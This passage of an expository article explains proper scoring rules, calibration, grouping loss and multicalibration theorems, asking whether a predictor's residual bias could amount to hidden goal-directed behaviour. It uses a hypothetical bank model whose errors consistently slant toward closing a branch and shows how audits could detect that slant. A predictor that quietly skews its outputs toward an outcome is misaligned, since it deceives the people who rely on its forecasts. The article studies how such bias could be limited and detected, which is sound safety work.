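# Residual bias in predictors trained with proper scoring rules: where it comes from and whether it could serve goals

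## Predictors, proper scoring rules and calibration

A predictor takes an input and returns probabilities for the possible outcomes. Examples include a weather model that gives a 30% chance of rain and a language model that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Engineers commonly train predictors with a strictly proper scoring rule, a formula that scores the stated probabilities and gives the best expected score only when they match the true ones. Unlimited training under such a rule should leave no errors, but real training is limited and leaves some systematic ones. The open questions are which errors remain and whether they could together produce behaviour that pursues a goal.

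Whether a predictor's residual bias could serve goals has become an active question in AI safety. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training an AI system only to predict, so that it can forecast what agents will do without being an agent. They want to avoid what they call implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They accept that any predictor they could build would be imperfect, so their case for safety depends on separating ordinary approximation error from errors that line up across many predictions and together cause harm. The tools for describing prediction errors come from weather forecasting and statistics, and long predate the AI debate.

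### Scoring rules

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he described forecasters who hedge or play the system because it is often easier to work out which forecast will earn a good grade than to predict the weather. He wanted a grading scheme that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed.

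His solution was to square the error. For a yes/no event, write 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and that number, so lower is better. (Brier himself added the squares for "rain" and "no rain" together, which makes his published scores exactly twice the modern ones.)

The other rule that matters here is log loss, also called cross-entropy. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, and it is measured in nats. The loss is 0.693 nats if the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of 50%, 4.6 nats if it gave 1%, and infinite if it gave zero.

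Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general definition. Let L(r, q) be the expected loss from reporting r when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if L(q, q) ≤ L(r, q) for every possible report r, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when r = q. (They write scores as rewards to maximise, which only flips the sign.)

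Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. A forecaster who reports r has an expected Brier score of 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which simplifies to (r − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest at r = 0.7, where it is still 0.21 because the outcome is uncertain. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25. Expected log loss is also lowest at 0.7, and rises from 0.611 nats there to 0.765 at 0.9.

| Report, when the true chance is 0.7 | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected absolute error |
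|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The last column shows absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome. Its expected value here is 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls until the report reaches 1, so a forecaster graded this way does best by claiming certainty about an event with a 70% chance. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same fault in the linear score, which rewards forecasters for overstating the probability of whatever they think most likely. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) lists a version of absolute error, called error rate, among the common ways of grading models of human choice.

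Some scoring rules are proper but not strictly proper. If a forecaster earns a point whenever the outcome they rated as more likely occurs, every report above 0.5 earns the same 0.7 points on average in this example. An honest report therefore maximizes the expected score, but so does an exaggerated one such as 0.99.

The table also shows that strict propriety determines the best report but not how two wrong reports compare. The Brier score rates 0.5 and 0.9 as equally bad, while log loss rates 0.5 as clearly better. d'Eon and colleagues point out that a guarantee about the perfect answer is not enough for simple models that cannot represent the truth, since every answer available to them is imperfect. The same holds for any predictor that training leaves short of the optimum, and the errors it keeps depend partly on which rule its designers chose.

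Every regular strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function, and every such function yields a strictly proper rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), a review, credits McCarthy with a general characterisation for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, Savage with using the rules as a foundation for subjective probability in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery with the complete version. For a yes/no event, the function is a curve G(q) that gives the best expected reward available when the true chance is q. For the Brier score, with its sign flipped to make it a reward, the curve is G(q) = −q(1 − q), a shallow bowl. The expected reward for reporting r is the height, at the true q, of the straight line that touches the bowl at r. Because the bowl curves upward everywhere, this line lies below it except at r. In the rain example, reporting 0.9 when the true chance is 0.7 gives an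 expected reward of −0.25, whereas reporting 0.7 gives −0.21.

The gap between the line and the curve is the excess loss: how much worse a predictor's expected loss is than that of the true probabilities. For the yes/no Brier score it is (r − q)². For log loss it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the outcomes have true probabilities q₁, q₂, … and the predictor states p₁, p₂, …, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ).

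When the true chance is 0.7 and the report is 0.9, this gives 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154 nats, the difference between the two log losses in the table.

Excess loss shrinks much faster than the error that causes it. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.71 adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score and about 0.00024 nats to the expected log loss. Reporting 0.9 would make the error 20 times larger and the Brier penalty 400 times larger. Under a strictly proper rule, the true probability always has the best expected score, but only by a small margin over nearby reports.

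### Calibration and accuracy

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 40% of the events it gives a 40% probability happen. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) call a predictor accurate if its stated probability is close to the true probability in each case. A predictor that states the true probabilities is both calibrated and accurate, but a predictor can easily have one property without much of the other.

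A forecaster who says "30%" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated over the year, but the forecast is nearly useless because it never separates wet days from dry ones. Meteorologists call it the climatological forecast and use it as a baseline. Brier gave an example with ten real forecasts, made on occasions when it rained three times. Saying 30% each time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, a better result, since lower is better.

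A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 makes the distinction exact. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, slightly adapted, a forecaster makes N forecasts and uses only a few distinct values P₁, P₂, and so on. Let nₖ be the number of times the forecaster states Pₖ, fₖ the fraction of those times on which the event happens, and b the overall frequency of the event. Then

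Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a large value is bad despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort days into wetter and drier groups, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the weather.

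Suppose half the days in the town are overcast, with a 50% chance of rain, and half are clear, with a 10% chance. Three forecasters would then score as follows.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 50% when overcast, 10% when clear | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Says 70% when overcast, 10% when clear | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

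The third forecaster exaggerates but still scores better than the first, who is perfectly calibrated. Anyone who noticed the exaggeration could correct it by reading "50%" wherever this forecaster says "70%", and Siegert shows that the reliability term equals the improvement from this relabelling. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) proved that the expected value of every strictly proper score splits in the same way, with the rule's own excess loss in place of the squared differences.

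Real forecasters do exaggerate. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time, and when they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They had skill, since it rained more often when they gave higher probabilities, but their high probabilities were much too high.

### Training and language models

Engineers train a predictor by running it on many examples, computing its average loss, and adjusting its parameters in small steps that lower that loss. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, the outcome is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is usually log loss. A base model is a language model that has had only this training.

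The products that most people use have also been through post-training, in which developers train the base model further on instructions, human ratings or rewards. Human raters do not apply a strictly proper rule to the model's probabilities, and a model may get a better rating by sounding surer than it should. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore study the calibration of base and post-trained models separately in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Arguments based on proper scoring apply directly to base models, but they need further assumptions to apply to post-trained ones.

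Training with a proper scoring rule does not guarantee that even a base model will predict the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the guarantee that the truth scores best applies to a search over all possible predictors, which nobody can carry out. Engineers search among networks of a fixed design, using a method that finds the best settings only approximately. Theorems that link low loss to calibration under these conditions need extra premises.

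### Residual bias

Residual bias is a systematic difference that remains after training between a predictor's probabilities and the true ones.

"True" here means true given the input. A forecaster with radar and one without it can both state true probabilities and still disagree, because they condition on different information. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the loss a separate term for differences in chance that the input does not reveal. Lacking relevant facts increases this term but does not make a predictor biased in the sense used here.

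Residual bias is systematic, which distinguishes it from chance variation. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, and that is the true chance every time. Five or fewer of those days will still be wet about 15% of the time. Over 100 such days the observed frequency typically differs from 70% by four or five percentage points, and over 10,000 days by about half a point. Bias doesn't shrink in this way as cases accumulate. Predictors also make scattered errors, a little high on one input and a little low on the next, with no pattern. An error counts as residual bias when it follows some feature of the inputs, such as overstating rain at coastal stations, and so recurs on new inputs with that feature. The feature can be complicated, and the pattern may have arisen by accident in a single training run.

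Miscalibration is the part of residual bias that shows when cases are grouped by stated probability. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a language model that is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Other errors cancel out within the groups. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe a case with two equally common kinds of input, one with a true chance of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. A predictor that always states 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test detects no error, but it is wrong by 40 percentage points on every input. Its excess loss is 0.16 on the Brier score and about 0.37 nats on log loss.

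Researchers call this hidden part the grouping loss, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) is devoted to estimating it in neural networks. For any strictly proper rule, and measured against the true probabilities given the input,

excess loss = miscalibration + grouping loss.

In a worked example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a classifier has an expected log loss of 1.12. Predicting the true probabilities would still give a loss of 0.64. Miscalibration accounts for another 0.29, and the last 0.19 would remain however the classifier's stated probabilities were relabelled.

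The hidden part matters for the question about goals because a predictor could overstate the chances in one set of cases, understate them in another, and still pass a calibration test perfectly by giving both sets the same number. Good calibration is evidence against some kinds of bias, but it cannot rule out a bias that favours one side. Low excess loss is stronger evidence because it limits both parts together, but it is harder to establish because measuring it requires the true probabilities or a good stand-in for them.

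### Goal-directed behaviour

Most residual bias has nothing to do with goals. A bank's model might overstate the risk of default for self-employed applicants because its training data contained few of them. That error is systematic and hurts people, but it serves no goal. If the model instead overstated risk wherever a high estimate would help get a certain branch closed, understated it wherever a low estimate would help, and otherwise showed no pattern in its errors, the branch closure would explain the errors better than any fact about the applicants or the data.

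From here on, goal-directed behaviour means outputs that systematically favour some outcomes in the world over others in a way that accurate prediction does not explain. The last condition is needed because predictors often have to describe agents. A language model that continues a swindler's letter with a plausible lie may be giving the true probabilities for how such letters continue. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish predicting agents from being one. They suggest that an agent could be recognised from outside because it would reliably produce an outcome that behaviour not aimed at that outcome would reach only with vanishing probability.

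There are other definitions, and some researchers doubt that any definition can be made objective, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues. The sense used here is closest to that of MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, who call behaviour goal-directed to the extent that one can predict it well by supposing that it optimises something. For example, a mouse that turns towards the cheese, whichever side it is on, fits this description. They also prove that under their measure a system has no goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. A predictor affects the world only through the people and programs that use its probabilities, so any goal it served would have to concern something they can affect. For example, a rain forecast could in principle serve a goal about umbrella sales, but not one about rain, because the people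 who use the forecast cannot change the weather.

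## What theorems guarantee with perfect and imperfect training

A strictly proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best report in a single case. A simple theorem extends this to whole predictors, under three conditions:

- The training data are unlimited and representative, meaning that they come from the same distribution as the cases the predictor will face.
- The model class, which is the set of predictors that training can choose from, contains one that states the true probabilities.
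- Training finds the predictor in the class with the lowest expected loss.

The trained predictor then states the true probability on every input, except perhaps on a set of inputs that has probability zero.

A predictor f gives an event probability f(x) on input x, and the true probability given x is f*(x). On each input, the excess loss of f is zero if f(x) = f*(x) and positive otherwise. Since the class contains f*, the lowest achievable average excess loss is zero. Excess loss is never negative, so a predictor that achieves this minimum must match f* on almost every input. It is therefore calibrated, both overall and within every subgroup of inputs, and has no residual bias.

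Inputs with probability zero under the training distribution add nothing to the loss, so the theorem does not constrain predictions for them. For example, a rain predictor trained only on data from coastal stations could reach the lowest possible loss and still be very wrong inland.

When a predictor's excess loss is small, its stated probabilities must be close to the true ones. Bao and Takatsu (2024) prove in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* that this kind of guarantee holds exactly when the scoring rule is strictly proper. They also prove that, for a broad class of such rules, the distance between the stated and true probabilities cannot shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss. For the Brier score, the excess loss is the average squared error, so an excess of 0.0001 means a root-mean-square error of 0.01. For log loss on a yes/no event, the excess is at least twice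 the average squared error, so an excess of 0.0002 nats guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 0.01. Because these errors are averages, an excess Brier score of 0.0001 is compatible with an error of ten percentage points on 1% of inputs and none elsewhere.

### Where the shortfall comes from

Real training falls short of all three conditions, and a standard formula splits the resulting excess loss accordingly. Let L(f) be the expected loss of predictor f on new cases. Let f₁ be the best predictor in the model class, f₂ the one in the class with the lowest average loss on the training data, and f₃ the one that training actually produces. Then

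L(f₃) − L(f*) = [L(f₁) − L(f*)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₃) − L(f₂)].

The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) describes approximation error as how much one loses by restricting the class. Estimation error comes from minimising the loss on a finite sample when the aim is low loss on new cases, and optimisation error comes from minimising the sample loss only approximately.

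Estimation error is the easiest to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a forecaster gives the same chance of rain every day, estimated from n days of records. If the true chance is q, the expected excess Brier score is q(1 − q)/n. With q = 0.7, this is 0.0021 after 100 days and 0.000021 after 10,000.

Optimisation error, unlike approximation error, can be negative. The predictor that fits the training data best may also have fitted chance patterns in that data, and stopping training early can then give a predictor that does better on new cases.

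Engineers have to trade off these three errors. A larger class lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error, and a larger dataset lowers the estimation error but takes longer to optimise over. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) treats this as a single problem of choosing the class, the number of examples and the precision of the optimisation to minimise the total error within a fixed computing time.

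The classical theory of this trade-off works badly for large neural networks. Its bounds on estimation error grow with network size, and for some networks in use they are too large to guarantee successful learning. As *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out, such bounds do not prove that learning fails, and very large networks need not generalise badly. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field's move from bounds on one kind of error at a time to analyses that cover all three together, each under its own assumptions.

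Any of the three errors can leave residual bias. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that approximation error and estimation error are similar to, but not the same as, statistical bias and variance respectively. Statistical bias is the average error of a learning method over many possible training sets, and variance is the scatter around that average. Residual bias belongs to the one predictor that training produced, so it can come from an accident of the training sample, which statisticians would count as variance.

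### A class whose best member is miscalibrated

Minimising a proper loss over a restricted class of predictors does not always produce a calibrated predictor. Błasiok and colleagues give a small example in which logistic regression is miscalibrated, although the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, claims that it is well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss directly.

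There are two equally common classes of case. When the outcome is 0, the input x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and when the outcome is 1, it is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only choose among smooth S-shaped curves of the form

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b)).

The best b is 0 by symmetry. The best slope a makes the average of x(y − f(x)) zero, where y is the outcome. Solving for a numerically gives a ≈ 1.45.

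| Input x | Best logistic prediction | How often the outcome is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.97 | 1 |

At x = 0.5, the predictor gives a probability of about 0.67 to an event that happens half the time. It would need a flat curve to be right in the overlap and a steep one to be right outside it, but it has only one slope. On average, its predictions are off by about 12 percentage points.

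The class also contains a perfectly calibrated predictor, the constant 0.5, which has a slope of zero. But its log loss is 0.693 nats, while the best logistic curve achieves 0.424, so minimising the loss leads away from calibration. The true probabilities would achieve 0.347. The difference of about 0.078 nats between the best curve and the truth is pure approximation error, and no amount of data or computing would remove it. (If an engineer stopped training at a slope of 1, the loss would be 0.439, which adds an optimisation error of 0.015.)

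### Calibration means that no relabelling helps

A relabelling is any function κ that replaces each stated probability v with another probability κ(v). Relabelling would improve the logistic predictor, for example by replacing 0.67 with 0.5 wherever the predictor states it, just as it would improve the exaggerating rain forecaster. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected loss.

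Suppose the predictor is calibrated. Then the event happens in a fraction v of the cases where it outputs v. Since the loss is proper, no other single label has a lower expected loss for this group, and averaging over the groups shows that no relabelling helps overall. Now suppose the predictor is not calibrated. Then for some outputs v, the event happens with a different frequency w. Relabelling each such v as w strictly lowers the expected loss, because the loss is strictly proper.

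This condition is much weaker than having the lowest loss of all. The forecaster who says "30%" every morning meets it. The condition also explains why some simple models should come out calibrated. A decision tree sorts inputs into a fixed number of leaves and gives each leaf a probability. Relabelling its outputs only changes those probabilities, so the result is still a tree in the same class. If training finds the best probabilities, no relabelling can lower the loss. Logistic regression lacks this property because most relabellings of its S-shaped curve produce curves the model can't represent.

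*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same fact as two guarantees for people who act on predictions. If someone acts as though a calibrated probability is correct, their average loss will equal the loss they expected. No other rule for turning stated probabilities into actions would have given them a lower average loss.

### How much loss a given miscalibration costs

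Perfect calibration is too much to ask of a neural network, so Błasiok and colleagues prove a version for approximate calibration. They consider only gradual corrections, which replace v with v + η(v), where η satisfies |η(u) − η(v)| ≤ |u − v|. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the amount by which the best such correction lowers the expected squared loss:

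pGap(f) = E[(y − f(x))²] − min E[(y − f(x) − η(f(x)))²].

Here E is the average over cases, and the corrected prediction must stay between 0 and 1.

They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, smCE:

smCE(f) = max E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))],

where the maximum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions η with values between −1 and 1. The function η works as a set of weights on the stated probabilities. The average is largest when the weights are positive where the predictor is too low and negative where it is too high. If a predictor overstates every probability by five points, a constant weight of −1 gives an smCE of 0.05.

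The weights must change gradually because the more familiar measure, expected calibration error, can jump when the forecasts barely change. Expected calibration error is the average distance between a stated probability and the frequency of the event among cases given exactly that probability. Suppose half of all days are certain to be wet and the other half certain to be dry, and the inputs reveal which. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated. If the forecaster says 50.1% on the wet days and 49.9% on the dry ones, the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.499, while the smooth calibration error rises only to about 0.0005.

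The main theorem is that, for every predictor and every distribution of cases,

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 smCE.

The proof for squared loss is short. Expanding the square shows that correcting f by η lowers the loss by

2E[(y − f)η(f)] − E[η(f)²].

The first term is at most 2 smCE and the second can only reduce the gain, which proves the right-hand inequality. For the left-hand inequality, let η be any permitted weights and let β = E[(y − f)η(f)]. Adding the correction βη(f) to f gains 2β² − β²E[η(f)²], which is at least β² because |η| ≤ 1. If the corrected prediction falls outside [0, 1], clipping it to that range cannot reduce the gain. The best correction therefore gains at least β² for every permitted η, and since smCE is the largest possible β, it gains at least smCE².

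If no gradual correction can lower the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A predictor that always gives a fair coin a 0.51 chance of heads reaches this bound exactly: correcting it can lower the loss by 0.0001, and its smooth calibration error is 0.01. Conversely, if the smooth calibration error is 0.01, a gradual correction can lower the squared loss by at most 0.02.

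Log loss needs a change of scale. If the true chances are 0.1 and 0.9 and a predictor states values ever closer to 0 and 1, its smooth calibration error approaches only 0.05, but the log loss that a correction could save grows without limit. Błasiok and colleagues therefore apply the corrections to the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the number that a neural network normally computes just before turning it into a probability. They allow 1-Lipschitz corrections of up to 4 in size, and define a matching error, smCE′, whose weights depend on the logit and change at most a quarter as fast as it does. The result is

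2 smCE′² ≤ pGap′ ≤ 4 smCE′,

and the ordinary smCE is never larger than smCE′. A remaining gap of 0.0002 nats thus limits the smooth calibration error to 0.01.

A small smCE is a useful but limited guarantee. The smCE is within a factor of two of a lower bound on how far, on average, the predictions would have to move to be perfectly calibrated. But *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that people who act on predictions with a small smCE can still do as badly as possible. Suppose the forecaster above mixes up the labels and says 49.9% on wet days and 50.1% on dry ones. The smCE is still about 0.0005, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance exceeds 50% makes the wrong choice every day. Gopalan and colleagues analyse the remedy of adding a little random noise to each prediction before acting on it, so that tiny differences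 no longer determine the choice. They prove that the noisy predictions do nearly as well as noisy, relabelled versions of any similar predictor.

### Why deep networks might come close

These theorems limit a trained network's calibration error by limiting how much an easy correction could still lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues first consider regularised training, which minimises the expected loss plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity, such as a layer. They assume that applying a gradual correction to any network in the class gives another network in the class, with at most one more unit of complexity. Then the trained network has a pGap of at most λ and an smCE of at most √λ. If a correction lowered the squared loss by more than λ, the corrected network would have a lower loss even with the added penalty, so the uncorrected network could not have been the minimum. With a penalty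 of 0.0001 per layer, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

This result supports one of their three proposed explanations for why modern networks are often well calibrated. In each case, there is a gap between what they prove and what engineers do.

| Proposed reason | What is proved | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers enlarge a network as long as this lowers its loss | If each network is the best of its size, and enlarging stops once it gains no more than α, the final pGap is at most α | Real training comes close enough to the best network of each size |
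| Training favours simple networks | Training with an explicit complexity penalty λ leaves a pGap of at most λ | Ordinary training behaves as if it had a suitable penalty, without anyone adding one |
| A gradual correction is an easy change for the training method to find | Nothing | Training has made all such changes by the time it ends |

The training method is stochastic gradient descent, which bases each small step on a few examples. Błasiok and colleagues call their conjecture about it speculative, but it is plausible because a deep network, unlike logistic regression, can represent a correction to its own output with a few extra layers.

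These results concern the loss on new cases. Older image classifiers fitted small datasets perfectly, so their training loss could be low even when their loss on new images could easily be reduced. A large language model that sees each text only once has less of this problem, because each training example is effectively a new case.

For language models, Nakkiran and colleagues extend the equivalence to many possible answers and to answers grouped by meaning, but they too have to assume that training leaves no easy improvements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) relies on a much simpler correction, which multiplies the probabilities of all answers above a certain probability threshold by a common factor s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they total 1. At s = 1, the derivative of log loss with respect to s equals the total probability the model gives these answers minus their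 true total probability. If changing s cannot lower the loss, the two totals must match. This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold, but almost any language model should be able to represent the correction.

### Guarantees for finite data

Two papers from 2025 remove the assumption of unlimited data. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study training on n examples with a penalty λ on the squared size of the predictor, a very common form of regularisation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

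smCE ≤ √(λ + optimisation error) + 6R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where the optimisation error is the shortfall on the penalised training loss, and R measures how well predictors in the class can fit pure noise. All three sources of error play a part here. Limited data and a rich class enter through the last two terms, and the restriction of the class enters through an assumption that correcting a predictor never leads out of the class.

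That assumption often fails. Fujisawa and Futami test it on kernel methods, which build a predictor by adding up bumps centred on the training examples. It holds for one type of bump, the Laplace kernel, but only when the input is a single number. It fails for the popular Gaussian kernel. The single-number case is useful because it covers recalibration, in which an engineer fits a correction to the output of an existing predictor. For the other cases, they prove a weaker bound. In its simplest setting, with the best choice of λ, this bound guarantees an smCE of 0.1 only with nearly three billion examples. It shows that calibration follows in principle, but it is far too loose to explain the calibration of any actual predictor.

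Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, analyse specific training methods, including gradient boosting, which adds up many decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. They prove that the best smooth calibration error reached on the training data falls in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof requires trees at least as deep as the number of input features, and the number of examples needed grows with two to the power of the depth. With 20 features, that factor is about a million. Engineers commonly get good calibration from much shallower trees.

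Futami and Nitanda's guarantees for kernel boosting and two-layer neural networks require that the training examples of the two outcomes can be separated with a clear margin, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It restricts the result to problems where the input nearly determines the outcome, so a predictor has little uncertainty to misestimate. Both papers cover only yes/no outcomes.

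Engineers can also measure directly how much a finished predictor could gain from relabelling. But Gopalan and colleagues proved in a 2025 paper that no fixed number of samples is enough to estimate the largest gain over all proper losses, even when only gradual relabellings are allowed. The estimate becomes feasible when relabellings never reverse the order of the predictions, as in isotonic regression, a standard repair method.

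### Calibration within subgroups

Relabelling cannot repair grouping loss. Suppose a predictor states 0.5 for two equally common kinds of case whose true chances are 0.9 and 0.1. Any relabelling would still give both kinds the same number, and someone can detect the error only by also looking at the inputs.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a standard of fairness, does so. It starts from a collection of auditor functions c(x, f(x)) with values between −1 and 1. A predictor is multicalibrated to within γ if, for every auditor function in the collection,

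|E[c(x, f(x)) (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ.

An auditor function that is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else checks whether the predictions are right on average for that group. In the example above, the group with a true chance of 0.9 makes up half of cases and has an average error of 0.4, so the violation is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is large. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. If γ = 0.01, the average error is at most ten percentage points in a group that makes up 10% of cases, but it can be any size in a group that makes up 1%.

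Auditor functions can take negative values, so they can describe a slant as well as a group. For the bank model whose errors all favour closing a certain branch, let c be −1 for applicants whose risk the model overstates and +1 for those whose risk it understates. If the slant averages one percentage point over all applicants, the violation for c is 0.01. Multicalibration with respect to a suitable collection of auditor functions would therefore limit goal-serving bias directly.

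If the predictor's loss is close to that of the true probabilities, the predictor is nearly multicalibrated for every auditor function, however complicated. The violation for an auditor function c is the average of c(f* − f), where f* is the true probability and f is the prediction, and it cannot exceed the root-mean-square error between them. An excess Brier score of 0.0001 therefore limits every violation to 0.01. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves an upper bound of this type for calibration within groups, and a lower bound showing that it is the best possible.

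The harder case is a network that is far from the truth because its class is too small. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that minimising the loss still yields multicalibration for most network sizes. The auditor functions in their result are all those that a network with k nodes can compute. For any small positive number α, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, a network with n nodes is multicalibrated to within √(α + ε) if its squared loss is within ε of the best for its size.

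The proof again works by correcting the error. If the violation for some auditor function is larger than √(α + ε), adding a suitable multiple of that function to the prediction lowers the squared loss by more than α + ε. The corrected predictor is a network with roughly k more nodes. So either the original network's loss was more than ε above the best for its size, or adding those nodes lowers the best achievable loss by more than α. The second case can happen at only a limited number of sizes, because the best achievable loss starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0.

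With k = 1,000 and α = 0.0001, there may be about ten million of these unlucky sizes, which is only 1% of the sizes up to a billion nodes. A small penalty on size avoids them all. For a simpler class of functions, Błasiok and colleagues prove that about as many unlucky sizes can occur as their bound allows, so a better result for neural networks would need a new argument.

The theorem covers networks that are nearly the best of their size on unlimited data, and it is unknown whether stochastic gradient descent finds such networks. The paper explicitly rejects the reading that training a neural network is enough to make it fair.

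An appendix to the paper on proper losses by Błasiok and colleagues, described earlier, gives the corresponding result for log loss, with no assumption about how training went. If an auditor function shows a violation of size β, adding a suitable multiple of that function to the logit lowers the log loss by at least 2β². Correcting the bank model's slant of one percentage point would therefore lower the loss by at least 0.0002 nats. For a slant of a tenth of a point, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.000002 nats, which training could easily miss.

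Another limit is that the theorem for networks of restricted size covers only patterns that a much smaller network can compute. Working out which loans would help to close the branch might take as much computation as estimating the risk itself. In that case, only an excess loss close to zero would rule out the slant.

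## Controlled experiments on data, capacity and training

Limited data, a restricted model class and imperfect optimisation can all leave residual bias, but theorems do not establish how much each contributes in practice. To measure this, researchers train networks that differ in one respect, such as the number of training examples or layers, and compare their calibration. Most of the early experiments used image classifiers, which can be trained many times with little compute. Studies from 2025 and 2026 extended some of these experiments to language models and revised several of the conclusions.

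### Expected calibration error

Most of these experiments report expected calibration error (ECE), in a version that sorts predictions into bins. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its most likely answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sorted test cases by confidence into 15 bins of equal width. They then compared the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy, the share of answers that were right:

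ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where bin m holds nₘ of the n cases. An ECE of 5% means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

Binning distorts the ECE in two opposite ways, as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) explain in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Putting different confidences into one bin tends to lower the ECE, because errors can cancel. Suppose half the cases in a bin have a confidence of 62% and an accuracy of 72%, and the other half have a confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 68%. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every confidence is wrong by ten points. Small samples tend to raise the ECE, because chance makes accuracy differ from confidence even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated.

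Using more bins reduces the cancelling but leaves fewer cases in each bin, which increases the sampling error. The sampling error is also larger for less accurate classifiers. In one family of image classifiers, Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate models had a higher or lower ECE than the others depending on the number of bins.

ECE also ignores every answer except the most likely one. A language model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, so ECE leaves most of its prediction unchecked. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) therefore also reports a version that covers all the answers, and one that puts equal numbers of cases in each bin. For all these reasons, small differences in ECE mean little, but some of the effects below are larger than ten points.

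### Repeated data

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network of a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet. They trained both on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, because its confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

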